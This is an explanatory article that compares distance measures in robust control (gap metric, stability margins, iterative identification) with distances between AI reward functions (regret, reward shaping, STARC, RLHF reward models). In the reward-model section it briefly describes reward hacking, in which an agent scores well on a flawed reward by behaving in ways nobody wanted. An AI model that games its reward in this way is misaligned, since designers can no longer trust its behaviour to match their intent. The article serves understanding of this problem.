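# Distances between systems in robust control and distances between AI reward functions

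## Feedback loops, reward functions and the need for a distance

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that deals with machines whose behaviour the designer knows only approximately. One of its main tools is a distance between systems, a number engineers use to work out how much may go wrong when a controller designed for one system runs on another. AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, has a similar problem with reward functions, the numerical scores that training maximises. The score used is seldom exactly the one the designers had in mind, and since 2020 researchers have proposed distances between reward functions too.

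### A car under cruise control

Cruise control holds a car at a speed the driver chooses. Engineers call the car the plant (the system to be controlled, or its mathematical model). The controller is the device that reads the speedometer and sets the throttle. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) uses the term closed loop when two systems influence each other in a cycle, and open loop when something breaks the cycle. A driver who wedges the pedal at a fixed depth runs the car in open loop.

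Rowell (2008), in *Dynamics and Control II*, works the example through with a first-order differential equation. A car of mass m, with friction proportional to its speed v, obeys

m dv/dt + B v = F + D

where B is the friction coefficient, F the force from the engine and D any outside force, such as the pull of a hill. With a constant F, no hill and a start from rest, the speed climbs towards F/B along the curve (F/B)(1 − e^(−t/T)), where T = m/B is the time constant. After four time constants the car is within 2% of its final speed.

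Now let the controller set the force in proportion to the error, F = K(v_d − v), where v_d is the desired speed and K is the gain. Substituting this into the equation gives

m dv/dt + (B + K) v = K v_d + D.

The closed-loop equation is still first-order, but feedback has changed its coefficients. For a car with m = 1,000 kg and B = 50 newtons per metre per second, a controller with K = 950 in the same units reduces the time constant from 20 seconds to 1. A hill that pulls back with 500 newtons slows the open-loop car by 10 m/s and the closed-loop car by 0.5 m/s. However, the closed-loop car settles at K/(B + K) of the desired speed, here 95%, and a larger gain would bring it closer.

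A system is stable if every bounded input produces a bounded output. The car is stable with or without this controller. But if a technician wires the speed signal backwards, the engine pushes harder the faster the car goes. The coefficient B + K becomes B − K, which is −900, and any deviation grows like e^(0.9t), about ninetyfold in five seconds. Feedback can therefore make a stable machine unstable, and Åström and Murray list oscillation and runaway behaviour among its dangers. Everything below assumes negative feedback, in which the controller subtracts the measured output from the desired one.

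### Transfer functions and the largest amplification

For a linear plant whose laws do not change over time, engineers pack the differential equation into a function of one complex variable, s. They feed in the signal e^(st) and look for an output proportional to it; the factor of proportionality is the transfer function P(s). For the car, with force as input and speed as output, substitution gives (ms + B)P(s) = 1, so

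P(s) = 1/(ms + B).

This expression goes to infinity at s = −B/m, so that point is called a pole. A plant of this kind is stable when all its poles have negative real parts. Setting s = iω makes the input an oscillation at frequency ω, and the values P(iω) are the frequency response. The plant multiplies the oscillation's amplitude by |P(iω)| and shifts its phase by the angle of P(iω).

The H-infinity norm of a stable system G is its largest amplification over all frequencies:

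‖G‖∞ = sup over ω of |G(iω)|.

For the car alone, the maximum is 1/B, or 0.02 m/s per newton, at ω = 0. With the controller running, the response of speed to an outside force is 1/(ms + B + K), whose norm is 0.001, so the controller reduces the worst-case amplification by a factor of twenty. At one radian per second, however, it reduces the amplification only from about 0.0010 to 0.0007, because the car's inertia already resists a force that changes so fast. *Some Function-Theoretic Issues in Feedback Stabilisation* (Young, 1998) interprets the norm physically as roughly the square root of the largest possible ratio of output energy to input energy.

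A loop contains more than one signal, and each of them has to stay bounded. With a plant P and a controller C under negative feedback, four transfer functions describe how disturbances at the plant's input and noise in the sensor travel round the loop:

1/(1 + PC), P/(1 + PC), C/(1 + PC), PC/(1 + PC).

Young calls the pair stable only if all four transfer functions are stable, since an instability in any connection is liable to burn that connection out. Checking only 1/(1 + PC) can miss an instability. Let P = 1/(s − 1), which is unstable, and C = (s − 1)/(s + 1). Then PC = 1/(s + 1), and 1/(1 + PC) = (s + 1)/(s + 2), which is stable. But P/(1 + PC) still has a pole at s = 1, so a small disturbance at the plant's input makes its output grow without limit. (Young's formulas have 1 − PC because they use the opposite sign for feedback; reversing the sign of C converts them to the form used here.)

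All of this assumes that the engineer knows P. In practice, the engineer has a nominal plant, a simplified estimate of the true plant, and hopes that the two are close. Young states the robust stabilisation problem as finding the largest neighbourhood of the nominal plant in which a single controller stabilises every plant. Defining a neighbourhood requires a measure of how close two plants are. An obvious candidate is the largest gap between their frequency responses, which is small when the same input produces nearly the same output from both plants, but this compares the plants in open loop and the controller will close the loop.

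### Policies, returns and regret

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability. Its expected return is

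J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ],

so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. A policy reads the state and sets the action, which makes it the counterpart of a controller, with the environment as plant. The reward function has no place in that loop. It acts during training, when an optimiser searches for a policy with a high J.

An environment has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A and at each step either stays or moves to the other state. The table gives three reward functions for this environment and the return of three policies under each, with γ = 0.9.

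| | True reward | Shaped reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| J of always staying in A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| J of going to B and staying | 18 | 18 | 9.9 |
| J of moving back and forth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going to B is best under the true reward, which expresses what we want. The proxy reward, which training optimises, undervalues B, so an agent that optimises it perfectly stays in A forever. Its true return is 10, but it could have been 18. The difference of 8 is the regret, which is the true reward lost by using one policy instead of a better one.

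The shaped reward looks stranger but does no harm. It is made from the true reward by potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Here Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. Along any path, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state, so the policy ordering (the ranking of all policies by expected return) stays the same.

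A naive distance ranks these cases the wrong way round. If we treat the four entries of each reward as coordinates and compute the straight-line (L2) distance, the harmless shaped reward is 13.5 from the true one and the harmful proxy is only 0.9 from it. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the same criticism in general terms. Multiplying a reward by a large positive constant can move it arbitrarily far without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

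They also reject two other ways of comparing a learned reward with the intended one. The first is accuracy on a test set, which covers only the kind of behaviour in that set, while optimisation moves the agent to other behaviour, where the two rewards may no longer agree. The second is to train a policy on the learned reward and score it with the true one, but this takes a lot of computation, and one cannot tell from a bad result whether the reward or the optimiser was at fault. The objection to test sets is close to the engineer's worry about open-loop comparison, which is that two systems can agree in open loop and still behave differently once a controller acts on their output.

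### Reward models learned from human choices

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the environment supplies the states, actions and transitions, but a designer has to supply the reward. Designers use a proxy because they often have only a loose description of the goal. A careless formula can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent scores well by behaving in ways nobody wanted. For language models, hardly anyone tries to write the formula by hand. Developers instead collect human judgments and fit a reward model to them, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

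The usual data are pairwise choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from a public dataset, PRISM: someone asks who the president of South Africa is, one model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds a caution about its last update, and the person prefers the latter. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

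P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the formula, two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, while an answer that leads by one unit is chosen 73% of the time and one that leads by two units 88% of the time. To fit the reward model, developers commonly take a trained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the formula. The data cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards, because only differences in reward enter the formula, and adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a given prompt leaves the fit unchanged.

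Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. The prompt plays the part of the state and the whole answer that of the action, usually in a single step with no discounting. Because the reward model is imperfect, Liu and colleagues explain, unrestrained optimisation may carry the policy far from its starting point and into the reward model's weak spots. The standard remedy is a penalty on that movement. The policy maximises

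E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The penalty strength β sets how hard the optimisation is, a small β meaning hard.

The optimal policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), so the effect of an error in the reward model depends on β. If two answers were equally likely before training and the reward model mistakenly scores the worse one higher by one unit, the trained policy picks the worse of the two 73% of the time with β = 1. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of the worse answer are about 22,000 to 1.

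The solution also shows which differences between reward models matter. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the best policy, so it is harmless that human choices do not determine this constant. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the penalty makes the best policy depend on the scale of the scores.

### What a distance has to deliver

A metric is a function d that assigns a number to each pair of objects. The number is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero exactly when the two objects are identical, and a detour through a third object is never shorter than the direct route. A pseudometric meets the same conditions, except that it can also be zero between different objects. A distance between rewards should be a pseudometric, because the true and the shaped reward in the table should count as the same even though they differ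 in three of four entries.

These conditions alone say nothing about damage. For that, the distance needs a link to a loss. Skalse and colleagues use a worst case: of all pairs of policies in which reward R₂ rates π₂ at least as high as π₁, take the pair for which switching from π₁ to π₂ loses the most return under R₁, and divide that loss by the full range of returns under R₁. Call the result W(R₁, R₂). They call a distance sound if it bounds this loss from above and complete if it bounds it from below, which together means

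L · d(R₁, R₂) ≤ W(R₁, R₂) ≤ U · d(R₁, R₂)

for some positive constants L and U that do not depend on the two rewards. (Completeness also includes a condition for rewards that rate all policies alike.)

The two-state example suggests a reason to consider all pairs of policies, even though training aims at the best one. Raising the proxy's reward for staying in B from 1.1 to 1.12 makes going to B optimal under the proxy, and the regret of a perfect optimiser drops from 8 to 0. Yet the proxy is hardly any better, and an optimiser that stops short of the optimum can still do badly with it. The largest loss over all pairs, before the division, falls only from 8.1 to 7.9.

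Either bound is easy to satisfy alone. Setting the distance between any two different rewards to 1 satisfies the upper bound, because the normalized loss never exceeds 1, but it puts rewards that differ by a rounding error as far apart as rewards with opposite goals. Setting every distance to zero satisfies the lower bound and is equally uninformative. A distance that satisfies both bounds is small exactly when the worst loss is small.

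In control, the loss is the reduction in a loop's stability or performance when the true plant replaces the nominal one. The gap metric, which compares the input-output pairs that two plants allow, entered control theory in 1980 to measure closeness in that sense. EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is unaffected by shaping and scale, followed in 2020. Both address the question of which distance between two models, or between two objectives, predicts the damage when one replaces the other.

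## Three plants that show why open-loop similarity misleads

Åström and Murray's textbook contains a small example of how far an open-loop comparison can mislead. It has three plants:

P₁ = 100/(s + 1), P₂ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²), P₃ = 100/(s − 1).

P₁ has the same form as the car under cruise control. P₂ adds two short lags to P₁, each with a time constant of 0.025 seconds, which a slightly slow sensor or motor might cause. P₃ differs from P₁ in one sign, which moves the pole from −1 to 1 and makes the plant unstable.

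### The same plants in open and closed loop

Suppose each plant starts at rest and receives a constant input of 1. The output of P₁ is 100(1 − e^(−t)), which climbs to 100. The output of P₂ also climbs to 100 and is never more than about 4.5 below P₁'s. *When are two systems similar?*, from the developers of the JuliaControl open-source control packages, works through this example. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to samples of P₁'s response and concludes that it would be very difficult to tell which of the two models fits better. That is true by eye, but a least-squares comparison of the two exact formulas would nearly always pick the right one, though engineers seldom have the exact formulas. The output of P₃ is 100(e^t − 1), which passes 600 within two seconds and keeps growing.

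Now close the loop with the same kind of controller as the car's, with its gain set to 1, so that C = 1. The response of the output to the desired value is PC/(1 + PC), which gives

100/(s + 101) for P₁ and 100/(s + 99) for P₃.

Both loops are stable and settle within about a twentieth of a second, at 0.99 and 1.01 times the desired value. With feedback, the unstable plant behaves almost the same as the stable one.

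With P₂ in the loop, the closed-loop poles are the solutions of (s + 1)(0.025s + 1)² + 100 = 0. Multiplying by 1,600 gives

s³ + 81s² + 1,680s + 161,600 = 0.

The Routh test checks from the coefficients alone whether all roots have negative real parts. For a cubic s³ + as² + bs + c, it requires a, b and c to be positive and ab to exceed c. Here ab is 136,080 and c is 161,600, so the loop is unstable. Solving the equation numerically gives an oscillation of about seven cycles per second that doubles in size roughly every half-second.

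The lags cause this by delaying the output. At about 41 radians per second, the output of P₂ runs half a cycle behind its input, and the plant amplifies the oscillation by a factor of 1.19. The half-cycle delay reverses the oscillation's sign, so the controller reinforces the oscillation when it subtracts the output. In open loop, the delay does no harm because the output never returns to the input.

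P₁ is closer to P₂ than to P₃ in the H-infinity norm, although its closed-loop behavior is more like that of P₃. JuliaControl computes a norm of 4.84 for P₁ − P₂, which is small beside P₁'s own norm of 100, and an infinite norm for P₁ − P₃, because that difference is unstable. The ν-gap, a distance designed for feedback, matches the closed-loop order. On its scale from 0 to 1, it is 0.89 between P₁ and P₂ and 0.02 between P₁ and P₃.

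### How hard the loop is driven

A controller gain of k changes the last coefficient of the cubic to 1,600(1 + 100k), so by the Routh test the loop around P₂ is stable for any positive gain below 0.84. JuliaControl reports that P₂ behaves reasonably well at a gain of 0.2. Its gain margin is above 4, so the gain could rise more than fourfold before the loop became unstable. Its phase margin is 47°, which is the extra delay, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop could tolerate. The table shows where each loop settles, as a multiple of the desired value.

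| Controller gain | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.33 | unstable |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.99 | unstable | 1.01 |

The open-loop impression that P₃ differs most from the other two is correct at the lowest gain but wrong at the highest. Which plant is closer to P₁ therefore depends on the controller. An engineer who is unsure of the lags can turn the gain down, but this makes the loop slower and less accurate.

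MIT's lecture notes *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) derive how much modeling error a loop can tolerate. Suppose the true plant is (1 + δ)P, where δ is the relative error at a given frequency. The loop reaches the edge of stability when 1 + (1 + δ)PC = 0, or δ = −(1 + PC)/(PC). It remains stable if the relative error stays below |1 + PC|/|PC| at every frequency and the true plant has as many unstable poles as the model. At 41 radians per second, using P₁ as the model of P₂ gives a relative error of 1.12. A loop around P₁ with gain 1 tolerates only 1.09 there, while one with gain 0.2 tolerates 2.3. The test does not cover P₃, which does very well in the loop but has an unstable pole that P₁ lacks.

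Raising the gain in a control loop increases the effect of the lags in P₂ but reduces the effect of the wrong sign in P₃. The two-answer example above was simpler, because a smaller β always magnified the reward model's mistake.

### Fitting a model for the loop it will serve

System identification means building a model from measurements of a plant's inputs and outputs. According to Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, engineers until the late 1980s usually identified the best model they could and then designed a controller as if the model were the plant. This works when the model is exact, but the quality of an approximate model depends on whether its errors fall where the intended use can tolerate them. Gevers takes 1/(s + 1) as the true plant and 1/s as the model. The model describes the plant badly, because under a constant input its output grows forever while the plant's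 levels off. But with a controller of high gain K, the two closed loops are K/(s + 1 + K) and K/(s + K), which are nearly the same.

The general rule follows from a line of algebra. If a plant P and a model P̂ run with the same controller, their closed-loop responses differ by

PC/(1 + PC) − P̂C/(1 + P̂C) = (P − P̂) · C/((1 + PC)(1 + P̂C)).

The closed-loop error is the open-loop error P − P̂ multiplied by a factor that depends on the controller. With C = 1, P₁ and P₃ are 200 apart at zero frequency, but the factor is about 1/10,000 in size, so the closed-loop difference is only 0.02. At 41 radians per second, P₁ and P₂ are only 2.7 apart, but the factor is about 2. Accuracy matters most around the crossover frequency, where |PC| falls through 1. Elsewhere a model can be poor, and *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design* (Gevers, 2001) says that even a huge error in its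 response to a constant input can be acceptable.

Recht (2026) draws the same lesson in *Reticulating Splines* about the simulators engineers now use to train robots: "Your model needs to be perfect in exactly the right places." Recht adds that one usually cannot know those places in advance. The formula suggests that this is because the factor contains the controller, which the engineer cannot design before having a model.

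Engineers deal with this problem by iterating. They run the plant with the present controller, record what happens, fit a new model to those data, design a new controller from the model, install it and repeat the process, much as developers may retrain a reward model on answers from the policy it helped to produce. Robert Skelton argued in a 1989 paper that this iteration was necessary. Zang, Bitmead and Gevers (1995), in *Iterative Weighted Least-squares Identification and Weighted LQG Control Design*, considered that his paper had gone unnoticed for too long. Several groups reached the same conclusion as Skelton independently in the early 1990s.

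One of them was at Delft, where Ruud Schrama described a scheme of this kind in Bosgra and Van den Hof's *Selected Topics in Identification, Modelling and Control* (1992). It rests on the triangle inequality

‖T(P, C)‖∞ ≤ ‖T(P̂, C)‖∞ + ‖T(P, C) − T(P̂, C)‖∞,

where T collects the four transfer functions of the loop and a small norm means good performance. The first term on the right is the performance the engineer designs for, and the second is the most that can be lost because the plant is not the model. Controller design reduces the first term and identification the second. The trouble is that identification can reduce the second term only for the old controller. If the new one is very different, the match may no longer hold, so Schrama raises the performance demand a little at a time.

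Schrama's example has a plant of order 9 (its transfer function has nine poles), models of order 5 and controllers of order 4. The first model came from open-loop data, and its frequency response was indistinguishable from the plant's wherever the plant's response was large. Over 19 rounds, the performance demand rose from 1 to 9.2. The last model matched the plant only between 1 and 2 radians per second, and its open-loop fit was the worst of those Schrama compared. Yet the controller designed from it did about as well as one of the same order designed from the plant. At a demand of 9.2, a controller designed from the first model would have destabilised the plant. This is a single simulated plant, but like P₁ and P₂ it shows that open-loop similarity can mislead, here with a model that an engineer would have trusted.

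Closed-loop data help even when the model has the right form and noise is the only source of error. Gevers simulates a plant that stays stable up to a feedback gain of 2.2, then estimates a safe limit from 1,000 measurements by taking the highest gain that stabilises every model in a 95% confidence region. Over 100 repetitions, the estimated limit averaged 1.36 from open-loop experiments and 2.04 from closed-loop experiments, though Gevers had set both kinds of experiment to produce equally large output variations. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996) prove more generally that identification in closed loop gives the best final performance when the set of candidate models includes the true plant and the controller depends smoothly on the model. For two common design goals, the ideal controller to use during the experiment is the one the engineer is trying to find.

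Recht objects that one cannot identify the parameters of a closed-loop system. If a plant obeys x[t+1] = a·x[t] + b·u[t] and the controller sets u[t] = k·x[t], the data determine only the sum a + bk, so any a and b with the same sum fit equally well. This is correct when no outside signal enters the loop. Gevers's closed-loop experiment avoids the problem by feeding in a random reference signal, so the input no longer depends on the output alone.

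### When the repetition fails to converge

Gevers shows that when the design goal is a prescribed closed-loop response, the gap between intended and actual output equals the model's error on closed-loop data, passed through a known filter. Even so, a better fit does not guarantee better control, because the data depend on the controller, which in turn depends on the model.

Let V(θ, φ) be the mean squared error of model θ on data from a loop whose controller came from model φ. The engineer wants the θ that minimises V(θ, θ), since adopting a model also changes the data. Each round instead holds φ at the previous model and minimises over θ alone. An artificial formula shows two ways in which this can go wrong:

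V(θ, φ) = (θ − 2φ + 1)² + φ².

Each round sets the new θ to 2φ − 1. The only fixed point is θ = 1, where the error is 1, although θ = 0.5 would give an error of 0.5. Unless θ starts at exactly 1, it moves farther away from 1 each round. For example, a start at 1.1 leads to 1.2, then 1.4, then 1.8.

Both failures occur in control. *Optimality and sub-optimality of iterative identification and control design schemes* (Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers, 1995) shows that the repetition need not reach even a local minimum of the design objective when the models are too simple to represent the plant. If one of the models is exact, it fits best under every controller, and the circularity does no harm. *Analysis of a Scheme for Iterated Identification and Control* (Åström and Nilsson, 1994) studies the resting points of a similar scheme. Zang and colleagues report that Åström and Nilsson found some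 that attract nearby models and some that repel them.

Zang and colleagues fitted third-order models to a simulated fifth-order plant and scored each controller by the output disturbance it let through plus a penalty for control effort, so lower scores are better. On the true plant, the controller designed from the open-loop model scored 11.74. The score fell to 7.77 after three rounds of refitting and redesign and to 6.86 after six, while the best controller designed with full knowledge of the plant scored 6.38. The score computed on the model only went from 1.21 to 1.20, so it did not reflect the improvement. It was also far too low, partly because the noise in the model was milder than the plant's. Zang and colleagues warn that the scheme diverged on other simulated plants, and they advise users to stop after a few rounds. Gevers agrees that most of the gain comes early and that divergence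 typically appeared only when people kept iterating.

The analysis of these failures also led Hjalmarsson and colleagues to a method that uses no model. Iterative feedback tuning uses experiments on the running loop to estimate how the real cost changes with each controller setting, then adjusts the settings to reduce that cost. Under reasonable conditions, it converges to a point where the cost has zero slope, provided every controller along the way keeps the loop stable. Gevers reports that at the chemical company Solvay, two to six rounds were typically enough to reduce the variance of the controlled quantity, by 25% for a flow in an evaporator and by 87% for a temperature in a distillation column.

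## The gap metric and the stability margin

Iterative feedback tuning avoids the question of how good a model is by doing without one. An engineer who keeps a model has to judge, before closing the loop, whether it is close enough to the plant. Subtracting one transfer function from the other is a poor way to judge this when either may be unstable. MathWorks' *gapmetric*, a page of documentation for the MATLAB engineering software, uses the pair

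P_u = 1/(s − 0.001) and P_s = 1/(s + 0.001).

The plant P_u = 1/(s − 0.001) is unstable and P_s = 1/(s + 0.001) is stable, but a deviation in P_u takes more than eleven minutes to double. A controller with C = 1 turns the two plants into 1/(s + 0.999) and 1/(s + 1.001), which are practically the same closed loop. Yet the open-loop difference P_u − P_s = 0.002/(s² − 0.000001) has an unstable pole, so its H-infinity norm is infinite. If we ignore the instability, the largest magnitude of the difference over all frequencies is 2,000. Halving each pole's distance from zero makes the closed loops even more alike but doubles this number.

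An early version of robust control theory compared plants by subtracting their frequency responses. Like the error test in MIT's lecture notes, it required both plants to have the same number of unstable poles. Young objects that the method needs this condition but there is no engineering reason for it, since a nominal plant and the true plant near it can easily differ in their number of unstable poles.

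### Graphs instead of transfer functions

Zames and El-Sakkary (1981) compared the graphs of the plants in *Unstable Systems and Feedback*, a paper for a 1980 conference. The graph of P is the set of all pairs (u, y) in which y = Pu and both signals have finite energy. A signal has finite energy if the integral of its square from time zero onwards is finite.

For a stable plant, every finite-energy input belongs to such a pair, but for an unstable plant only some do. If 1/(s − 1) starts at rest and receives a brief push in one direction, its output grows without limit, so the graph contains no pair with that input. But the input (1 − 2t)e^(−t), which pushes one way for half a second and then the other way, produces the output te^(−t), which dies out. An input belongs to a pair in this plant's graph only if its Laplace transform has a zero at s = 1, which cancels the unstable pole.

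In a stable loop, finite-energy disturbances produce a finite-energy plant input and output, and this pair of signals belongs to the plant's graph. The graph therefore contains every input-output pair that such disturbances can produce in a stable loop, and it is the same kind of object for stable and unstable plants.

### The gap as an angle

The simplest plant multiplies its input by a constant, y = ku. Its graph is a line of slope k in the plane with coordinates u and y. Let Π₁ and Π₂ be the orthogonal projections onto two such lines, which send every point to the nearest point on the line. The gap between the lines is ‖Π₁ − Π₂‖, the largest factor by which the matrix Π₁ − Π₂ stretches a vector. If the first line is the horizontal axis and the second makes an angle θ with it, the matrices are, row by row,

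Π₁ = [1, 0; 0, 0] and Π₂ = [cos²θ, cos θ sin θ; cos θ sin θ, sin²θ].

Their difference is sin θ · [sin θ, −cos θ; −cos θ, −sin θ]. The matrix in brackets is a reflection, which leaves lengths unchanged, so the gap is sin θ. In terms of the gains, it is

|k₁ − k₂| / √((1 + k₁²)(1 + k₂²)).

Gains of 1 and 2 are 0.32 apart, while gains of 100 and 200 are 0.005 apart. Even 100 and −100 are only 0.02 apart, because both lines are nearly vertical. P₁ and P₃ have gains of 100 and −100 for a constant input, which is why the distance between those two plants is small.

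For plants with dynamics, the graph is a subspace of an infinite-dimensional space of signal pairs, and the definition stays the same:

gap(P₁, P₂) = ‖Π₁ − Π₂‖.

Renganathan (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric*, lists equivalent definitions, one of which is easier to picture. Each pair of unit energy in the graph of P₁ has a distance to the nearest pair in the graph of P₂. The largest such distance is the directed gap from P₁ to P₂, and the gap is the larger of the two directed gaps. Both directions are needed because they can differ. If a line lies in a plane, the directed gap from the line to the plane is 0, but the directed gap from the plane to the line is 1 because the plane contains vectors at right angles to the line. de Does and Schumacher (1994), in *Interpretations of the Gap Topology*, describe the gap as the sine of the largest angle between the graphs. The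 gap always lies between 0 and 1.

A small plant can show how the gap treats instability. Compare a plant whose output is always zero with ε/(s − 1), where ε is tiny. At every frequency the two responses differ by at most ε. The zero plant accepts the input e^(−t). The inputs in the graph of ε/(s − 1) have a Laplace transform that is zero at s = 1, which means that they are all at right angles to e^(−t). No pair in that graph is therefore closer to (e^(−t), 0) than the pair of zero signals, and the gap is 1 however small ε is. This is the right answer for feedback, since a proportional controller can stabilise ε/(s − 1) only with a gain above 1/ε. (Vinnicombe's ν-gap compares plants frequency by frequency and catches such cases with a condition on winding numbers.)

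### Coprime factors and the graph metric

Computing a gap requires a usable description of the graph, which engineers get by writing the plant as a fraction P = N/M of two stable transfer functions. The factors are coprime if they have no common zero in the right half-plane, boundary and infinity included, much as coprime integers have no common divisor. They are normalised if |N|² + |M|² = 1 at every frequency. The graph of P then consists of all pairs (Mq, Nq), where q is any finite-energy signal. For the slow pair,

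N = 1/(s + c) for both plants, M_u = (s − 0.001)/(s + c), M_s = (s + 0.001)/(s + c),

with c = √(1 + 0.001²), or about 1.0000005. An unstable pole of P has become a zero of M, and moving that zero across the imaginary axis hardly changes M. The factors of the two plants differ only by 0.002/(s + c), whose norm is just under 0.002.

Vidyasagar (1984), in *The graph metric for unstable plants and robustness estimates for feedback stability*, used such factors to define another distance, the graph metric. Write G for the column with entries M and N. The directed distance from P₁ to P₂ is

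inf ‖G₁ − G₂Q‖∞ over all stable Q with ‖Q‖∞ ≤ 1,

and the metric is the larger of the two directed distances. The transfer function Q matches each pair in one graph with a pair in the other. Vidyasagar's restriction on its size made the metric difficult to compute. In 1988, Georgiou, in *On the computation of the gap metric*, showed that dropping the restriction gives exactly the gap of Zames and El-Sakkary, which engineers can compute with known methods from interpolation theory.

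The restriction can at most double the distance. If some Q achieves ‖G₁ − G₂Q‖∞ = δ, then Q has norm at most 1 + δ, because normalised factors preserve energy. Dividing Q by 1 + δ makes it satisfy the restriction and adds at most δ to the error. The graph metric therefore lies between the gap and twice the gap.

For the slow pair, setting Q = 1 gives an upper bound of 0.002 on the gap. MathWorks reports 0.0021, presumably because its software searches to a finite tolerance. MathWorks contrasts this pair with two stable plants, 50/(s + 50) and the same plant followed by the lag 8/(s + 8).

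| Pair of plants | Largest difference in frequency response | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(s − 0.001) and 1/(s + 0.001) | 2,000 | 0.002 |
| 50/(s + 50), without and with the lag | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The lag matters under strong feedback. With a proportional gain of 100, the loop without the lag settles smoothly in about a millisecond. Adding the lag makes the loop oscillate at about 32 cycles per second and take over a tenth of a second to settle.

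### Measuring what a loop can tolerate

Whether a gap of 0.61 is dangerous depends on the controller. In the standard loop, a disturbance d enters at the plant's input and r is the desired output. (Sensor noise acts like r with the opposite sign.) The plant's actual input u and output y are then

u = (d + Cr)/(1 + PC) and y = (Pd + PCr)/(1 + PC).

The matrix H(P, C) that turns (d, r) into (u, y) contains the same four transfer functions that all have to be stable:

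H(P, C) = 1/(1 + PC) · [1, C; P, PC].

Its norm is the largest factor by which the loop amplifies outside signals. The stability margin is the reciprocal,

b(P, C) = 1/‖H(P, C)‖∞,

or zero if the loop is unstable. With one input and one output, the margin is the smallest value over all frequencies of

|1 + PC| / √((1 + |P|²)(1 + |C|²)),

which is never greater than 1. MathWorks' *ncfmargin*, another page of the documentation, gives 0.3 as the level above which robustness is generally good.

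The margin is also the sine of the angle between the plant's graph and the controller's. For constant gains, the controller allows the pairs (−Cy, y), which form a line, and the formula above gives the sine of the angle between this line and the plant's line. When the lines coincide, 1 + PC is zero and the loop breaks down. In the general case, a loop is stable when every finite-energy pair (d, r) splits in exactly one way into a pair from the plant's graph and a pair from the controller's, and H maps (d, r) to the plant's part. If the two graphs are nearly parallel, splitting a small disturbance can require two large pairs that almost cancel, so a small angle means a large amplification.

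MathWorks computes a stability margin for the plant 4/(s − 0.001) of 0.71 with the controller C = 1 and 0.10 with C = 10. The higher gain amplifies fast sensor noise tenfold before it reaches the plant, and it makes the loop more sensitive to fast dynamics missing from the model. When MathWorks adds an unknown error of up to 1 to the plant's frequency response, the loop with C = 1 tolerates almost all of it, while the loop with C = 10 tolerates only a tenth.

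For some plants, no controller can achieve a good margin. Georgiou and Smith (2008), in *Feedback Control and the Arrow of Time*, measure how easy a plant is to control by the best margin any controller can achieve. For 1/(s − a), their formula reduces to √((1 − a/√(1 + a²))/2), which is 0.71 for a = 0.001 and 0.05 for a = 10. They also compare an ordinary bicycle with one steered by the rear wheel. In their model, the rear-steered bicycle's unstable pole coincides with a zero at 1.5 metres per second, so its best margin falls to 0 and no controller can keep it upright. At higher speeds it becomes rideable again.

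### The Georgiou-Smith theorem

*Optimal robustness in the gap metric* (Georgiou and Smith, 1990) shows that a controller C that stabilises a plant P also stabilises every plant whose gap from P is at most β if and only if the stability margin b(P, C) is greater than β.

With constant gains, this is plane geometry. The plant's line and the controller's line meet at an angle whose sine is b. Turning the plant's line by less than this angle cannot make the two lines coincide, but turning it by exactly this angle in the right direction does. De Does and Schumacher extend the argument to subspaces with an inequality for angles. If two plants' graphs are at most an angle θ apart, replacing one plant with the other reduces the angle to the controller's graph by at most θ. The "only if" half means that some plant at a gap of exactly b(P, C) makes the loop unstable, so the margin is not an underestimate.

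The same work showed that maximising this margin gives the greatest tolerance to errors in the normalised factors N and M. Young explains that, for small β, the plants within gap β of P are exactly those obtained by adding stable errors of combined norm below β to N and M. A controller designed for the largest margin therefore tolerates an unstable pole that the model lacks, as long as the factors change little.

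The loop also keeps part of its margin after a change of plant. Renganathan gives the bound

b(P′, C) ≥ b(P, C) − gap(P, P′).

In a MathWorks example, a feedback loop around the plant (s + 2)/(s² + 5s + 10) has a margin of 0.196, and the gap between this plant and (s + 1)/(s² + 3s + 10) is 0.139. The bound therefore guarantees a margin of at least 0.057 with the new plant, and the actual margin is 0.0995. An error in the controller also reduces the guaranteed margin, so the gap between the intended and installed controllers has to be subtracted as well.

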